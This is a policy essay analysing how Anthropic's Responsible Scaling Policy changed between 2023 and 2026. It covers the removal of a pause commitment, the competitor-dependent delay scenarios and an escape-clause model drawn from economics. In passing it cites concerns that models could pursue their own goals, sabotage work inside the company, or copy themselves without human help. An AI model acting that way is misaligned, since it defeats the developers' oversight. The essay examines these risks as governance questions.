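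The defenders' argument does not show that every strong promise would ruin the company, though they are right that an honest weak promise is better than a misleading strong one. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic reported that it had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place by itself and at reasonable cost. It was concerned about higher levels. As an example, it cited RAND, a research organisation that grades the security of model weights on a scale up to SL5, the level meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable hacking institutions. RAND had called SL5 "currently not possible".

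That example sets a higher bar than Anthropic's own advice, which recommended that developers reach roughly SL4, one level below SL5, for the two thresholds where state-level theft matters most. Karnofsky may be right that SL4 would still take years, but a quotation about SL5 does not establish that. At most, the argument from ruin supports removing a promise to stop at the higher levels, where the required safeguards may be impossible for one company to achieve. It does not justify leaving Anthropic free to continue if its existing ASL-3 protections fail. Anthropic retained its promise to maintain those protections whatever its rivals do, but Williams and Freund noted that it is unclear whether the company would pause if it could not.

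### Pressure to find that a model is safe

If crossing a threshold would force a company to stop, the people who run the tests have a reason to find that the model has not crossed it. Karnofsky said he felt this pressure at Anthropic. If the company had declared that a model had reached the CBRN-4 threshold, the old policy would have required a severe slowdown, which he thought would do little for the public. He also described pressure to conclude that planned safeguards were on course to be strong enough. He did not think that Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions.

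This is testimony from someone with a stake in the new policy, and outsiders cannot easily check it. The public record does show how much room for judgement there was. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the AI R&D-4 threshold, set for models that could do the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic was relying mostly on arguments it found reasonable, not on fixed tests, for this model.

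Reaching AI R&D-4 would have required Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing its own goals, but it would not by itself have forced a pause. So this case shows that a threshold decision can be subjective, not that the threat of a pause distorted it.

Removing the consequence does reduce the temptation, and a company may describe danger more frankly when it loses nothing by doing so. But such frankness may also change nothing. Under version 3.0, findings about a model still have consequences, though lighter ones. If Anthropic concludes that a model is "highly capable", it may have to delay development in the situations described below, and it may need an outside review. That term has already proved hard to define, and Anthropic revised its definition in April 2026 and again in July.

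In the July revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic decided that its test for models that speed up AI research would not be met if overall progress stayed constant or slowed, even if progress was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI. Its reason was that the threshold should capture the start of rapid self-improvement, when each generation of AI speeds up the next. That reason is coherent, but it means that a model could have a large effect on research without meeting the test. A company that didn't want a model to meet the test could change the definition as well as misread the results, and no rule in version 3.4 prevents that.

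A different remedy would be to keep the stop and have someone with no stake in the outcome decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Karnofsky's evidence supports that remedy at least as well as it supports removing the stop.

### Tests that cannot settle the question

Anthropic also argued that its thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Biology was its main example. Its models passed most of the tests that it could run quickly, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic then supported a large laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished.

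Karnofsky had expected tests to reveal a recognisable danger line, early enough for companies to avoid serious harm and late enough to persuade governments. He now thinks he was wrong. Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could not make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expects this uncertainty to last a long time.

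In the biology example, the rule worked inside the company despite the uncertainty. Anthropic could not rule out the danger, so it applied the safeguards. Its old policy required it to treat a model as having crossed a threshold in that situation. But the uncertainty hurt the attempt to convince others, because a company that is unsure whether its own model is dangerous has a weak case for asking its rivals to stop.

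Unnecessary caution does more harm as the required safeguards become more demanding. Adding filters to a model that may turn out to be harmless is a tolerable mistake, but stopping work for several years because nobody can prove that a model is harmless would be an enormous one, especially if competitors kept going. Uncertainty is therefore a much stronger argument against an automatic long pause than against an automatic short delay during which the company gathers evidence.

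A precise rule can also misdirect effort. Karnofsky said that the ASL-3 security standard led Anthropic to concentrate on a few measures, especially limits on how quickly data can leave its network. He thought those limits were a reasonable bet but worried that the company had neglected less glamorous security work. Employees also disagreed about what the standard required, and some believed it was meant to stop even sophisticated colleagues from stealing the model weights. These are good reasons to write safeguard requirements carefully and revise them, but they have little to do with whether a company should stop when it hasn't met those requirements.

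Unlike a running assessment of risk, a fixed threshold provides a clear moment to raise the alarm, even if its exact position is somewhat arbitrary. Chris Painter of METR, whom Mowshowitz quoted, agreed that methods for assessing risk were falling behind the models and welcomed Anthropic's plans for more transparent reporting. But he worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm.

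### Withdrawing a model that people already use

A strict rule could also cause harm by forcing a company to abruptly withdraw a model that a hospital or security team depends on. A sudden replacement could break their systems if nobody had time to test it. Anthropic did not give this as a reason for version 3.0, but it expressed concern for continuity in older texts, such as its 2023 promise of responsible continued service to existing customers. Under version 3.0, when the company justifies going ahead by comparison with its rivals, it should also discuss any benefits of keeping existing models available.

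The concern is legitimate, but it applies only to a model that people already rely on, so it cannot justify releasing a new one or continuing a training run. Even for an existing model, it is a better reason to withdraw the model gradually or replace it safely than to leave it in use indefinitely. Version 2.2 already allowed for replacement with a less capable model below the threshold.

### What Anthropic put in place of the pause

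Version 3.0 separates Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry from its plan for itself; the old policy had combined them. The recommendations describe what it would take to keep catastrophic risk reliably low. Anthropic expects to carry out its own plan whatever other companies do. It promises to advance the industry recommendations but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

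Anthropic's recommendations for developers differ most from its own plans at the higher thresholds. For a model that could help a skilled team make new kinds of biological weapons, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats. For models that could automate AI research, its plans include ambitious security research, central records of its AI development and tests of whether its models behave as intended. Anthropic could do all of this and still fall short of its own recommendations, and the policy would not automatically require it to stop.

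Williams and Freund described this as a change of starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with demanding safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not match them. Under the new one, it starts with less demanding safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

In return, Anthropic committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and some used only internally. Each report must explain whether the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists safety goals against which it grades itself. Williams and Freund first reacted badly to version 3.0 but came to view it more positively, largely because of these documents. They valued the attention to internal models, which can be dangerous before release, and the fact that Anthropic had not weakened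 any safeguard already in use. But they still thought that dropping the pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They expected that a Risk Report admitting a high risk but defending the release would not cause the same reaction as a broken promise to pause.

The Roadmap is meant to create pressure without the threat of a stop. Karnofsky thinks staff may be better motivated by a goal they can reach, and that the leadership has publicly endorsed, than by one they think impossible. In one favourable example, Anthropic recorded in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) that it had finished building an internal method for finding jailbreaks in October 2026, almost three months before its target date. It had set that goal with "moderate confidence", so meeting it was not trivial, though Anthropic assessed its own success. A goal that conflicts with a major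 release would be a harder test. Mowshowitz doubted that the prospect of missing a public goal would push the company as hard as the prospect of having to stop.

### The three scenarios in Appendix A

Anthropic kept some commitments to delay but made them depend on its competitors. These commitments are in Appendix A of version 3.0 and remained in version 3.4. The first two apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams.

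| Situation | What has to be established | What Anthropic promises | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has, or will very soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it has the argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
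| Competitors have strong safety measures | There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it has done so |
| General upleveling | There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
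| Anything else | Nothing | No specific commitment | No |

The situation that worries Anthropic most is in the last row. Suppose Anthropic and two competitors are about to build highly capable models, and one of the competitors has poor safeguards. Neither commitment to delay applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and not every competitor is safe. A single careless company releases Anthropic from the second commitment, however careful the others are. This follows from the collective-action argument, but it makes the promise to pause weakest when the industry is most dangerous.

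The phrase "clear evidence" narrows the first commitment further. It binds Anthropic only if the company has clear evidence about what competitors will not soon achieve, although competitors keep their unfinished models secret. Anthropic acknowledged that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies and will have to use its judgement. If the evidence is unclear, the most natural reading is that it has no duty to delay. The competitor clause in OpenAI's 2025 framework reverses this burden by requiring OpenAI to rigorously confirm a rival's conduct before relaxing its safeguards.

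Anthropic did not define a "significant lead" in months or any other unit. It can end a delay without clear evidence, as soon as it no longer believes that it has such a lead. Because a pause would itself shrink the lead, this commitment can never require Anthropic to fall behind. In effect, the company promises to use its head start for safety until the head start runs out. That is still a real promise, since a company that was a year ahead, and said so, could have to delay for most of a year. But a company that considered itself two months ahead might not have to delay at all, because two months might not count as significant.

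Karnofsky saw the appendix mainly as a statement of intentions and thought its benefits and drawbacks were both small. He worried that a stricter promise, such as pausing unless Anthropic had proof that its competitors were proceeding, could force a very costly stop that nobody thought useful. Mowshowitz objected for a different reason: matching careful competitors is not reassuring if their safeguards are still inadequate, because the danger depends on how good the safeguards are, not on how they compare.

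### Freedom to pause in other cases

Some readers took the appendix to mean that Anthropic would pause only in the listed scenarios. In version 3.1, from April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remained "free to take measures such as pausing" whenever it thought them appropriate, and that this had also been true under version 3.0. By version 3.4, Anthropic had added to the appendix that it "would strongly consider pausing" to improve the safety of its models in cases the scenarios do not cover.

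These sentences are useful as a signal to employees, who can cite them when they argue for a delay, but they add no obligation. Every company is free to delay its own product, and it can keep a promise to strongly consider something just by considering it. A pause outside the scenarios is now plainly an option, and the delay of November 2026 shows that the company may use it. Mowshowitz promised in April to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Whether six weeks of postponed training and a halt to new releases meet that description depends partly on how long the halt lasts.

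None of the other revisions changed this. Version 3.2 gave the LTBT more influence over outside reviews, and version 3.3 redefined the threshold for new biological weapons.

### Escape clause, deletion or regulation

If the problem is that competitors may not stop, the obvious solution is for the company to promise to pause unless a competitor goes ahead. Version 2.2 already contained something close to this in footnote 17, and Karnofsky and METR had both proposed similar exits. The collective-action argument therefore explains why a stop rule needs an escape clause, but not why Anthropic should remove the rule itself.

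The two versions differ when Anthropic reaches a threshold first. Version 2.2 would have required it to keep its safeguards until a competitor's conduct triggered footnote 17. Version 3.0 lets it cross without the recommended safeguards unless one of the scenarios applies. Mowshowitz saw this as the important change. The old wording read like an emergency exit, whereas the new wording lets Anthropic go first even if the added risk is not small. A company that does so may become the careless competitor that releases others from their promises.

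Karnofsky considered keeping the old rule until Anthropic needed its escape clause. He thought employees would then have two conflicting plans, one for reachable goals and one for safeguards they believed impossible. He also doubted that using the clause would alarm anyone, and feared it would teach other companies that they could drop promises as soon as they became inconvenient. These practical objections are serious, but they rest on his other arguments, about unreachable safeguards and unclear thresholds, not on collective action. They are strongest for the highest thresholds, so they would justify a narrower rule, with a firm promise to stop where Anthropic knows what safeguards it needs and can build them, and a conditional promise beyond that.

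The argument supports regulation most directly, because a law can stop competitors too. Anthropic agrees that its recommendations would work best if third parties decided which developers had to prove their systems safe and whether the proof was good enough. Williams and Freund concluded that, by its own logic, the company should push harder for stronger rules than it had. They also suggested less demanding promises that Anthropic could make alone, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals.

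Karnofsky regards the shortage of political will as a constraint that Anthropic has to work with, but critics answer that Anthropic contributes to it. In a comment that Mowshowitz reproduced, I.M.J. McInnis argued that developers have a responsibility to tell the public that a pause is possible and desirable, and that Amodei had instead dismissed the idea in his essays. Mowshowitz also argued against Karnofsky using his own observation that lawmakers more readily require what companies already do. If so, a company that gives up a commitment to pause makes it harder to write that commitment into law.

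By late 2026, Anthropic was asking for more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation and wrote that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong. According to Scripps News, he called for mandatory testing by government agencies or third parties, and for risk assessments that cover models used only inside the companies. Such tests could identify a dangerous model, but developers would still have a competitive reason to continue unless the law also gave someone the power to stop every developer that had one. Until such a law exists, the collective-action problem is a good reason for Anthropic to make its promise conditional, but that doesn't make it a good reason for Anthropic to let itself cross a threshold first.

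## Why an escape clause can strengthen a commitment if using it is costly

Critics and defenders argue mainly about whether a developer should have a way out of its promise. A third view starts from the fact that it always has one, because a company can rewrite a voluntary policy whenever it likes, and focuses on how much the company loses by taking each way out. If a developer would lose a lot by using an escape clause, it will use it only when it has a strong reason, and the promise may outlast a stricter one. If it would lose almost nothing, the critics are right that the pause is optional.

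Economists and political scientists developed this idea for central banks and trade agreements. Companies differ from governments in ways that weaken the comparison with AI developers, but the economic and political models help distinguish clauses that protect a commitment from clauses that make it optional.

### Promises that stop being worth keeping

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, argued that a government that always does what is best at the moment can end up worse off than one that follows a fixed rule, because people act on what they expect the government to do later. The committee that awarded them the Nobel Prize (2004) described this as a time-consistency problem, in which the plan that was best in advance is no longer the best choice when the time comes to carry it out.

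"Rules Rather than Discretion" gives the example of a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody built houses there, so it announces that it will not pay for dams. If people believed this, they would stay away. But once the houses exist, protecting them is the better choice. People foresee this, so they build, and army engineers put up the dams.

Patents pose the same problem, which governments have solved by fixing their length in advance. The prospect of a patent encourages people to invent things, but once an invention exists, society would gain by letting everyone copy it. If a government reconsidered each patent at that point, there would soon be few new inventions.

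Kydland and Prescott's main application was inflation. In their model, unemployment in a given period is

u = λ(xᵉ − x) + u*,

where x is actual inflation, xᵉ is the inflation people expected, u* is the natural rate of unemployment and λ is a positive constant. Unemployment falls below its natural rate only if inflation is higher than people expected. Once firms and workers have set wages on the assumption of stable prices, the government can gain by creating a little inflation. But they know this, so they expect inflation and set wages accordingly. In the end x equals xᵉ, unemployment is back at u*, and the country has inflation with nothing to show for it. Kydland and Prescott stressed that this does not require policymakers to be "stupid or evil".

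A promise to pause has a similar weakness. Much of its benefit to the developer comes early, when staff decide to join, outsiders decide to trust the company and lawmakers decide what to leave to voluntary action. By the time a dangerous model is ready, those decisions have been made and pausing only hurts the developer. A chief executive who then judged the case on its merits could sincerely conclude that releasing the model was better. A promise to withdraw a model already in use is closer to the flood plain case. Customers who doubt that a company would cut off a hospital will build their systems on its model, and their dependence then gives the company a reason not to withdraw it.

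Kydland and Prescott recommended rules simple enough for the public to notice when a policymaker departs from them. They also wanted the rules to change slowly, and suggested that new monetary and fiscal rules passed by Congress take effect only after two years, except in emergencies. So even this classic argument against discretion allowed an exception, provided that ordinary changes were slow. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required board approval for a change and publication before it took effect, which is much easier to satisfy than a two-year wait.

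### Overruling a central banker at a price

Fixed rules work badly in unexpected situations. Lohmann (2003), in *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, gave the example of a government that tells its central bank to keep inflation at 2%. This would be the wrong policy in a bank run, a natural disaster or a war, so the government would want an exception for these cases. But it might also want to use the exception just before an election.

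In her earlier model, from *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992), a government gets some flexibility without giving up the rule. It appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. Average inflation falls, but the banker also does too little when a shock hits the economy. The government therefore keeps the power to dismiss the banker, but incurs a penalty if it uses that power.

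After a small shock, the government would lose more than it gained by dismissing the central banker, so the banker can ignore its wishes. After an extreme shock, dismissal would be worthwhile, and the banker, expecting this, gives way just enough to keep the job. Debelle and Fischer, in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?*, summarised the result as a bank that responds proportionately more strongly to large disturbances than to small ones.

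How well this works depends on how much the government would lose by dismissing the banker. If it would lose nothing, the banker would have to give the government what it wanted every time, and the appointment would achieve nothing. If it would lose so much that it could never dismiss the banker, the country would get no relief in a crisis.

In an AI company, whoever can object to a release is in the position of Lohmann's central banker. OpenAI's chief executive, for example, is allowed to decide without the Safety Advisory Group. If overruling the group has few consequences for the chief executive, then by Lohmann's reasoning its members will tend to recommend what they expect the chief executive to accept.

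It also implies that outsiders should be careful about what they infer from a record with no overrides. In her model, the government never dismisses the banker, yet the banker gives way under pressure. Similarly, if an AI company's management had never overruled its safety staff, it might have respected their judgement throughout, or the staff might have expected to be overruled and given way first.

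### How trade agreements price an exit

Lohmann's model explains why a cost is useful, and *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) examines how large that cost should be. Most trade agreements let a country temporarily suspend its promises, for example when a surge of imports threatens an industry. Under the escape clause of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a country that did this had to compensate the exporters it hurt or accept retaliation of equal value.

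In their model, two governments both gain in the long run from low trade barriers, but each is tempted to raise its own. The temptation varies with how hard its industries lobby, which neither government can predict. Without an escape clause, one violation ends the agreement for good. An escape clause lets a government under heavy pressure protect an industry for one period, pay a penalty and then return to the agreement with its reputation intact. Its partner tolerates this because it may one day want to do the same.

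The effect of an escape clause depends on the size of its penalty, k, compared with a critical value, K, at which a government would be indifferent between accepting the penalty to stay in the agreement and leaving for ever. If k is very small, governments use the clause constantly and the agreement achieves little. If k is greater than K, nobody uses the clause, and a government under severe enough pressure leaves. Over a long enough period, such an agreement almost certainly collapses. Between these extremes, governments keep their promises in ordinary times and accept the penalty for suspending them in bad times.

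The trade record fits this account. Governments invoked GATT's escape clause only 150 times between 1950 and 1994. From 1970 on, they used antidumping duties more than 2,000 times. These duties target imports sold at unfairly low prices and require no compensation. Governments also pressed exporting countries to accept "voluntary" limits on their sales. The counts do not prove that governments avoided the escape clause because it could require compensation or bring retaliation, since the two measures also have different requirements, and only an antidumping case needs a complaint about unfair pricing. But negotiators in the Uruguay Round, the talks that created the World Trade Organization, acted as if that was the reason. They made the escape clause easier to use by removing the exporters' right to retaliate for the first three years of a measure, and they banned the voluntary limits that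 governments had used instead.

Rosendorff and Milner found that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and most of the treaties from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks had no clause for temporary suspension, though some allowed a country to withdraw after giving notice. They suggested this was because leaders face fewer sudden domestic pressures over weapons than over trade. An AI developer's position looks more like trade, because a rival's release can change within days how much the developer loses by pausing.

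If a country uses an escape clause in a trade agreement and refuses to compensate its partners, they can punish it by withdrawing their own concessions. A developer that promises to pause has no partner that can do this, so nothing in the arrangement makes it compensate anyone for using an exception.

A flat penalty is also a poor fit for an AI pause. In trade, it separates governments that badly need relief from those that do not, as the agreement intends. If AI developers could pay a flat fee to continue without their required safeguards, the companies with the most revenue at stake would pay it, whether or not their substitute protections were any good. The penalty therefore has to depend on the quality of the substitute protections, and somebody has to judge that quality. The trade institution in Rosendorff and Milner's model has an easier task, since it only checks that a country has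 paid.

### A worked example

A small calculation shows how these ideas apply to a pause commitment. All the numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

A developer needs another four months to finish the safeguards its model requires. Pausing costs it 50 a month, or 200 in total. Interim measures cost 2. The developer could also amend its policy to remove the requirement, which would damage its reputation by the equivalent of 80. It chooses whichever option costs least.

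Suppose first that the policy has an undefined interim-measures clause, one with no test that anyone outside the company can check. The developer invokes the clause at a cost of 2 and never pauses. If the policy has no such clause, the developer still never pauses, because amending the policy costs 80 and pausing costs 200. Deleting the clause makes the promise look much firmer but only raises the cost of breaking it from 2 to 80.

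Next, suppose that the developer may use interim measures only if an independent reviewer approves them. Applying costs 5. The reviewer approves 90% of adequate packages, meaning those that protect as well as the required safeguards, and 20% of inadequate ones. If q is the chance of approval, the expected cost of applying is

5 + 2q + (1 − q) × (the cost of pausing or of amending, whichever is lower).

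The table gives the results for two amendment costs, 80 and 250.

| Policy | Amending costs 80 | Amending costs 250 |
|---|---|---|
| Undefined clause | Pays 2, never pauses | Pays 2, never pauses |
| No clause | Amends for 80, never pauses | Pauses every time, at a cost of 200 |
| Reviewer, adequate package | Amends in 10% of cases; expected cost 14.8 | Pauses in 10% of cases; expected cost 26.8 |
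| Reviewer, inadequate package | Amends in 80% of cases; expected cost 69.4 | Pauses in 80% of cases; expected cost 165.4 |

When amending the policy costs 80, the reviewer doesn't cause any pauses. The developer applies even with an inadequate package, because the reviewer might approve it anyway. The expected cost of applying is 69.4, which is less than the cost of amending. If the reviewer refuses, the developer amends the policy instead of pausing.

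When amending costs 250, the developer accepts a refusal and pauses, because pausing costs only 200. With the escape clause, it then pauses mostly when its substitutes are poor. A rule with no clause would make it pause every time, even when the substitutes are as good as the real safeguards and the delay makes nobody safer.

A reviewer still lets through one inadequate package in five, which is a lot if the danger is a biological weapon. Someone who thought that adequate packages were rare, or that a single mistake would be disastrous, could reasonably prefer the stricter rule, which has no escape clause, as long as the company would keep it.

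The developer might not keep the commitment if the safeguards took longer. A six-month pause would cost 300. Without the clause, the developer would instead amend the rule at a cost of 250, which would also remove the requirement for every later model. With the reviewer, it would apply for an exception first, and 90% of adequate packages would let it continue with the rule intact. In this case the clause strengthens the commitment. It adds no pauses for the current model, but it gives the rule a good chance of surviving to govern the next one. Lohmann described this kind of design with a German engineering word, *Sollbruchstelle*, a part meant to break under stress so that the rest of the machine survives.

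The reviewer also gives the developer a reason to build better substitutes. When amending costs 250, having an adequate package instead of an inadequate one lowers the developer's expected cost by 138.6, so the developer would pay up to that amount to make an inadequate package adequate. The undefined clause gives it no such reason, because invoking the clause costs the same with either package.

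In every version, the least costly exit determines the strength of the commitment. Raising the cost of amendment from 80 to 250 has no effect while the developer can invoke an undefined clause at a cost of 2. Adding a strict reviewer also produces no pauses if amendment still costs 80. A binding promise therefore has to address both exits at once, much as the trade negotiators did.

### Who makes an exit expensive

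The example takes the cost of amendment as given, but in practice that cost depends on who notices the amendment and what they can do about it. Lohmann called this an audience cost. In her account, a promise binds a policymaker if it creates a clear line and an audience that will punish anyone who crosses it.

Audiences differ in how much power they have and how much they understand. French voters could punish a government for devaluing the franc, but most would not have listened to an explanation of why German reunification justified it. Specialists can tell a good excuse from a bad one but have less power. The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, regularly missed its yearly money-supply target and explained why to the experts who followed it, and its reputation did not suffer. Lohmann thought the ideal audience would be both powerful and well informed, and that institutions usually have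 to approximate it by answering to several groups.

Anthropic's 2025 policy did not promise to show an interim plan to anyone beyond the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), so a penalty of 2 for using the clause is plausible. Amendments are public, but the people who read safety policies closely are mostly researchers, raters and bloggers, who can judge an excuse but have little power to penalize a company for a poor one.

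Reputation alone probably could not impose a cost as high as 250. Duffy and Heinemann (2018) found that reputation was a poor substitute for a binding commitment by central banks, and that announcements and greater transparency had only small or passing effects. They also found that a binding commitment handled supply shocks better than any discretionary policy, so policymakers gained nothing from being flexible. This weakens the case for flexibility, but the study compared binding commitment with discretion, not with a rule that policymakers can suspend at a cost.

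Developers also decide how costly their own escape clauses are to use. In *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule?*, Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992) argued from Latin American cases that governments make strong commitments only once they are fairly likely to keep them, by which point the commitments may no longer be needed. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite fits this pattern, since the company kept firm commitments only to the ASL-3 protections it already had in place.

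The cost also has to fall on the person who decides whether to use the clause. Obstfeld (1991), in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, showed that a cost borne by society does not by itself lead a policymaker to use an escape clause well. He thought it essential to penalise the policymaker alone, for example with a pay cut. Part of the cost of a broken safety promise falls on other people. If Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic's rewrite makes it harder for companies and governments to trust one another, Anthropic's management will bear only a fraction of that damage.

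### What the example leaves out

The developer in the example knows that its model needs the safeguards. When a threshold is uncertain, the pressure Karnofsky described could instead lead a developer to conclude that its model has not crossed it, which could be easier than applying to a reviewer. A stricter clause makes this way of avoiding it more attractive, just as governments turned to antidumping duties when the official clause was burdensome.

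The example also leaves out staff. Employees who object to weak interim measures can resign or speak out, which would make it harder for a developer to use the clause or amend the commitment. But staff could also push for using the clause, since people who have spent a year on a model often want it released. The example also has no time limit on approval, although a deadline would make it harder to rely on interim measures for long.

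Rivals would change how much a developer loses by pausing. Obstfeld's main objection to escape clauses that carry a penalty is that other people's expectations can make using them more attractive. If workers expect their government to devalue the currency, they demand higher wages, which raise unemployment and make devaluation more tempting. Devaluing may then be worth the political damage. The same penalty can therefore produce a system that works well or one that is much worse than a permanently fixed exchange rate.

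For an AI developer, the equivalent would be investors and competitors who assume that it will never really stop. They would plan around its release date, which would make a pause more costly for the developer. If this raised the monthly cost in the example from 50 to 65, a four-month pause would cost 260, and an amendment cost of 250 would no longer prevent an amendment.

Finally, amending the policy might cost more after a reviewer had publicly refused an application, because it would look like defiance. Suppose that an amendment costs 80 beforehand and 220 after a refusal. A developer with an adequate package would apply, and would pause if the reviewer refused. A developer with an inadequate package would face an expected cost of 165.4 if it applied, so it would amend immediately for 80 instead. The only developers to pause would then be those with adequate packages that the reviewer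 had refused by mistake.

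## Which exits Anthropic used between 2023 and 2026

When one of its requirements came close to binding, Anthropic could meet it, use an escape clause, judge that the model had not crossed the threshold, or amend the requirement. On the public record, it relied on amendment and never announced that it was using an escape clause. That record does not support critics' fear that the interim-measures clause would be the main way out.

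| Date | Requirement | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Test models on a fixed schedule, with a sixfold safety margin | Fell slightly short, reported it and loosened the rules |
| March 2025 | Define the next safety level's tests in advance | Amended the text |
| May 2025 | Protect model weights from most insiders | Amended the text eight days before a launch |
| May 2025 | Apply ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 | Met the requirement, by its own assessment |
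| February 2026 | Take extra steps if a model reaches AI R&D-4 | Judged that the model had not reached it |
| February 2026 | Pause if the safeguards for higher thresholds are not ready | Amended the text |

### Four small shortfalls in 2024

When Anthropic replaced the first version of its policy in October 2024, it also reviewed its compliance with that version and reported four shortfalls. It finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It replaced the placeholder tasks for measuring a model's autonomy with others it thought better, although the policy arguably required an update first. Some tests left out basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as prompting it to reason step by step. In one domain, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold margin between the warning threshold and the dangerous capability, so Anthropic relied on observation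 and rough predictions.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk, which was plainly true of the three-day delay. The weak prompting matters more, because a test that underestimates a model's capabilities can leave the model without safeguards it needs. Anthropic thought a serious underestimate was unlikely, but it was assessing its own incomplete tests.

Anthropic responded to the weak prompting by tracking such gaps, and to the other three shortfalls by changing the policy. It extended the testing interval to six months, clarified the ambiguous wording and dropped the sixfold margin. It had sensible reasons, since teams working to a three-month deadline had put frequent testing ahead of better testing, and nobody could yet predict a precise margin with confidence. Still, one of the two lessons Anthropic drew from falling short of its rules was that they needed to be more flexible.

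The same rewrite made a larger change that was not among the shortfalls. Under the first version, a model able to survive and copy itself without human help would have triggered stronger safeguards. Anthropic explained in its changelog that it had turned this threshold into a checkpoint, which leads only to more testing and faster preparation. It now believed that the abilities first described did not call for ASL-3 protection. It also withdrew a promise to guard its existing models against distillation, in which someone trains a copy on another model's answers. Anthropic did not say how close its models were to the old autonomy threshold, so outsiders cannot tell whether it had avoided a requirement or corrected a badly placed one.

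### Two amendments before Claude Opus 4

In 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4, including the tests that would warn of it, by the time it reached ASL-3. The aim was to know what the next danger looked like before building a model one level below it. Anthropic dropped the promise in version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, effective 31 March 2025. It argued that abilities do not fall into neat levels, so the commitment added needless complexity. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

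Less than eight weeks later, Anthropic released its first model under ASL-3 protections, the point by which it would have had to keep the old promise. Critics said that Anthropic had released a risky model without doing what it had pledged. An Anthropic employee replied that the policy did specify ASL-4 thresholds and that the company had tested the new model against them. Version 2.1 had added one such threshold, for models that could substantially help a state weapons programme. But the policy still did not include the warning tests promised in 2023 or describe the ASL-4 safeguards. The missing description matters more for a pause commitment, because nobody can hold a company to safeguards it has not described.

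The critics also objected that Anthropic had removed the promise quietly. On its public page of policy updates, Anthropic listed the new thresholds and the new commitment but not the promise they replaced, which readers had to find in the changelog at the back of the policy. A company spokesperson denied that Anthropic could change the policy at any time, saying that changes required the board's approval.

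The next amendment, version 2.2 of 14 May 2025, narrowed the required protection against theft by insiders. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), the ASL-3 Security Standard covered "most insider risk" and excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. Version 2.2 excluded anyone who had access to the systems that process model weights or could request it for a limited time.

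Eight days later, Anthropic announced that it had put ASL-3 protections in place for Claude Opus 4 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). Anthropic called the amendment minor. It argued that an amateur seeking a biological weapon was more likely to get help through a jailbreak than through stolen weights, and that few employees could steal the weights. For models that could automate AI research, it mainly worried that the models themselves would sabotage work inside the company.

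One outside researcher found the argument about biological weapons defensible but the one about AI research weak, because a rival or hostile state could steal the model and use it to speed up its own research. The researcher also noted that hackers commonly get in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that does not defend against its own staff may be less protected from outsiders too. Anthropic had not said how many people the new exclusion covered. In a later exchange, an Anthropic employee interpreted "insider" to include staff at the cloud companies that host its models. A critic estimated that this reading excluded 2,000 to 3,000 people, while other readers had assumed 50 to 100. The employee offered to seek a clarification.

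The timing also raised the suspicion that Anthropic may have been out of compliance in the days before the amendment, since it had little reason to lower the standard a week before the launch if its security already met the old one. The same researcher listed innocent explanations. Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too expensive to keep, or it might have decided only after 14 May that the model needed ASL-3 protection. Another possible explanation is that, as Anthropic said, it chose to apply the ASL-3 standard early, before it knew whether it had to. Outsiders cannot check any of these explanations.

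### Meeting the ASL-3 standard

Whatever its reason for amending the standard, Anthropic put substantial protections in place. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the company decided after Claude Sonnet 3.7 to prepare them for its next model. For deployment, Anthropic installed classifiers, separate AI models that read Claude's inputs and outputs and block dangerous answers. It also offered rewards for finding universal jailbreaks, prompting strategies that reliably defeat the safeguards. For security, it added more than 100 controls. One requires a second person to approve any employee's access to model weights, which restrains some of the insiders whom the amended standard left out.

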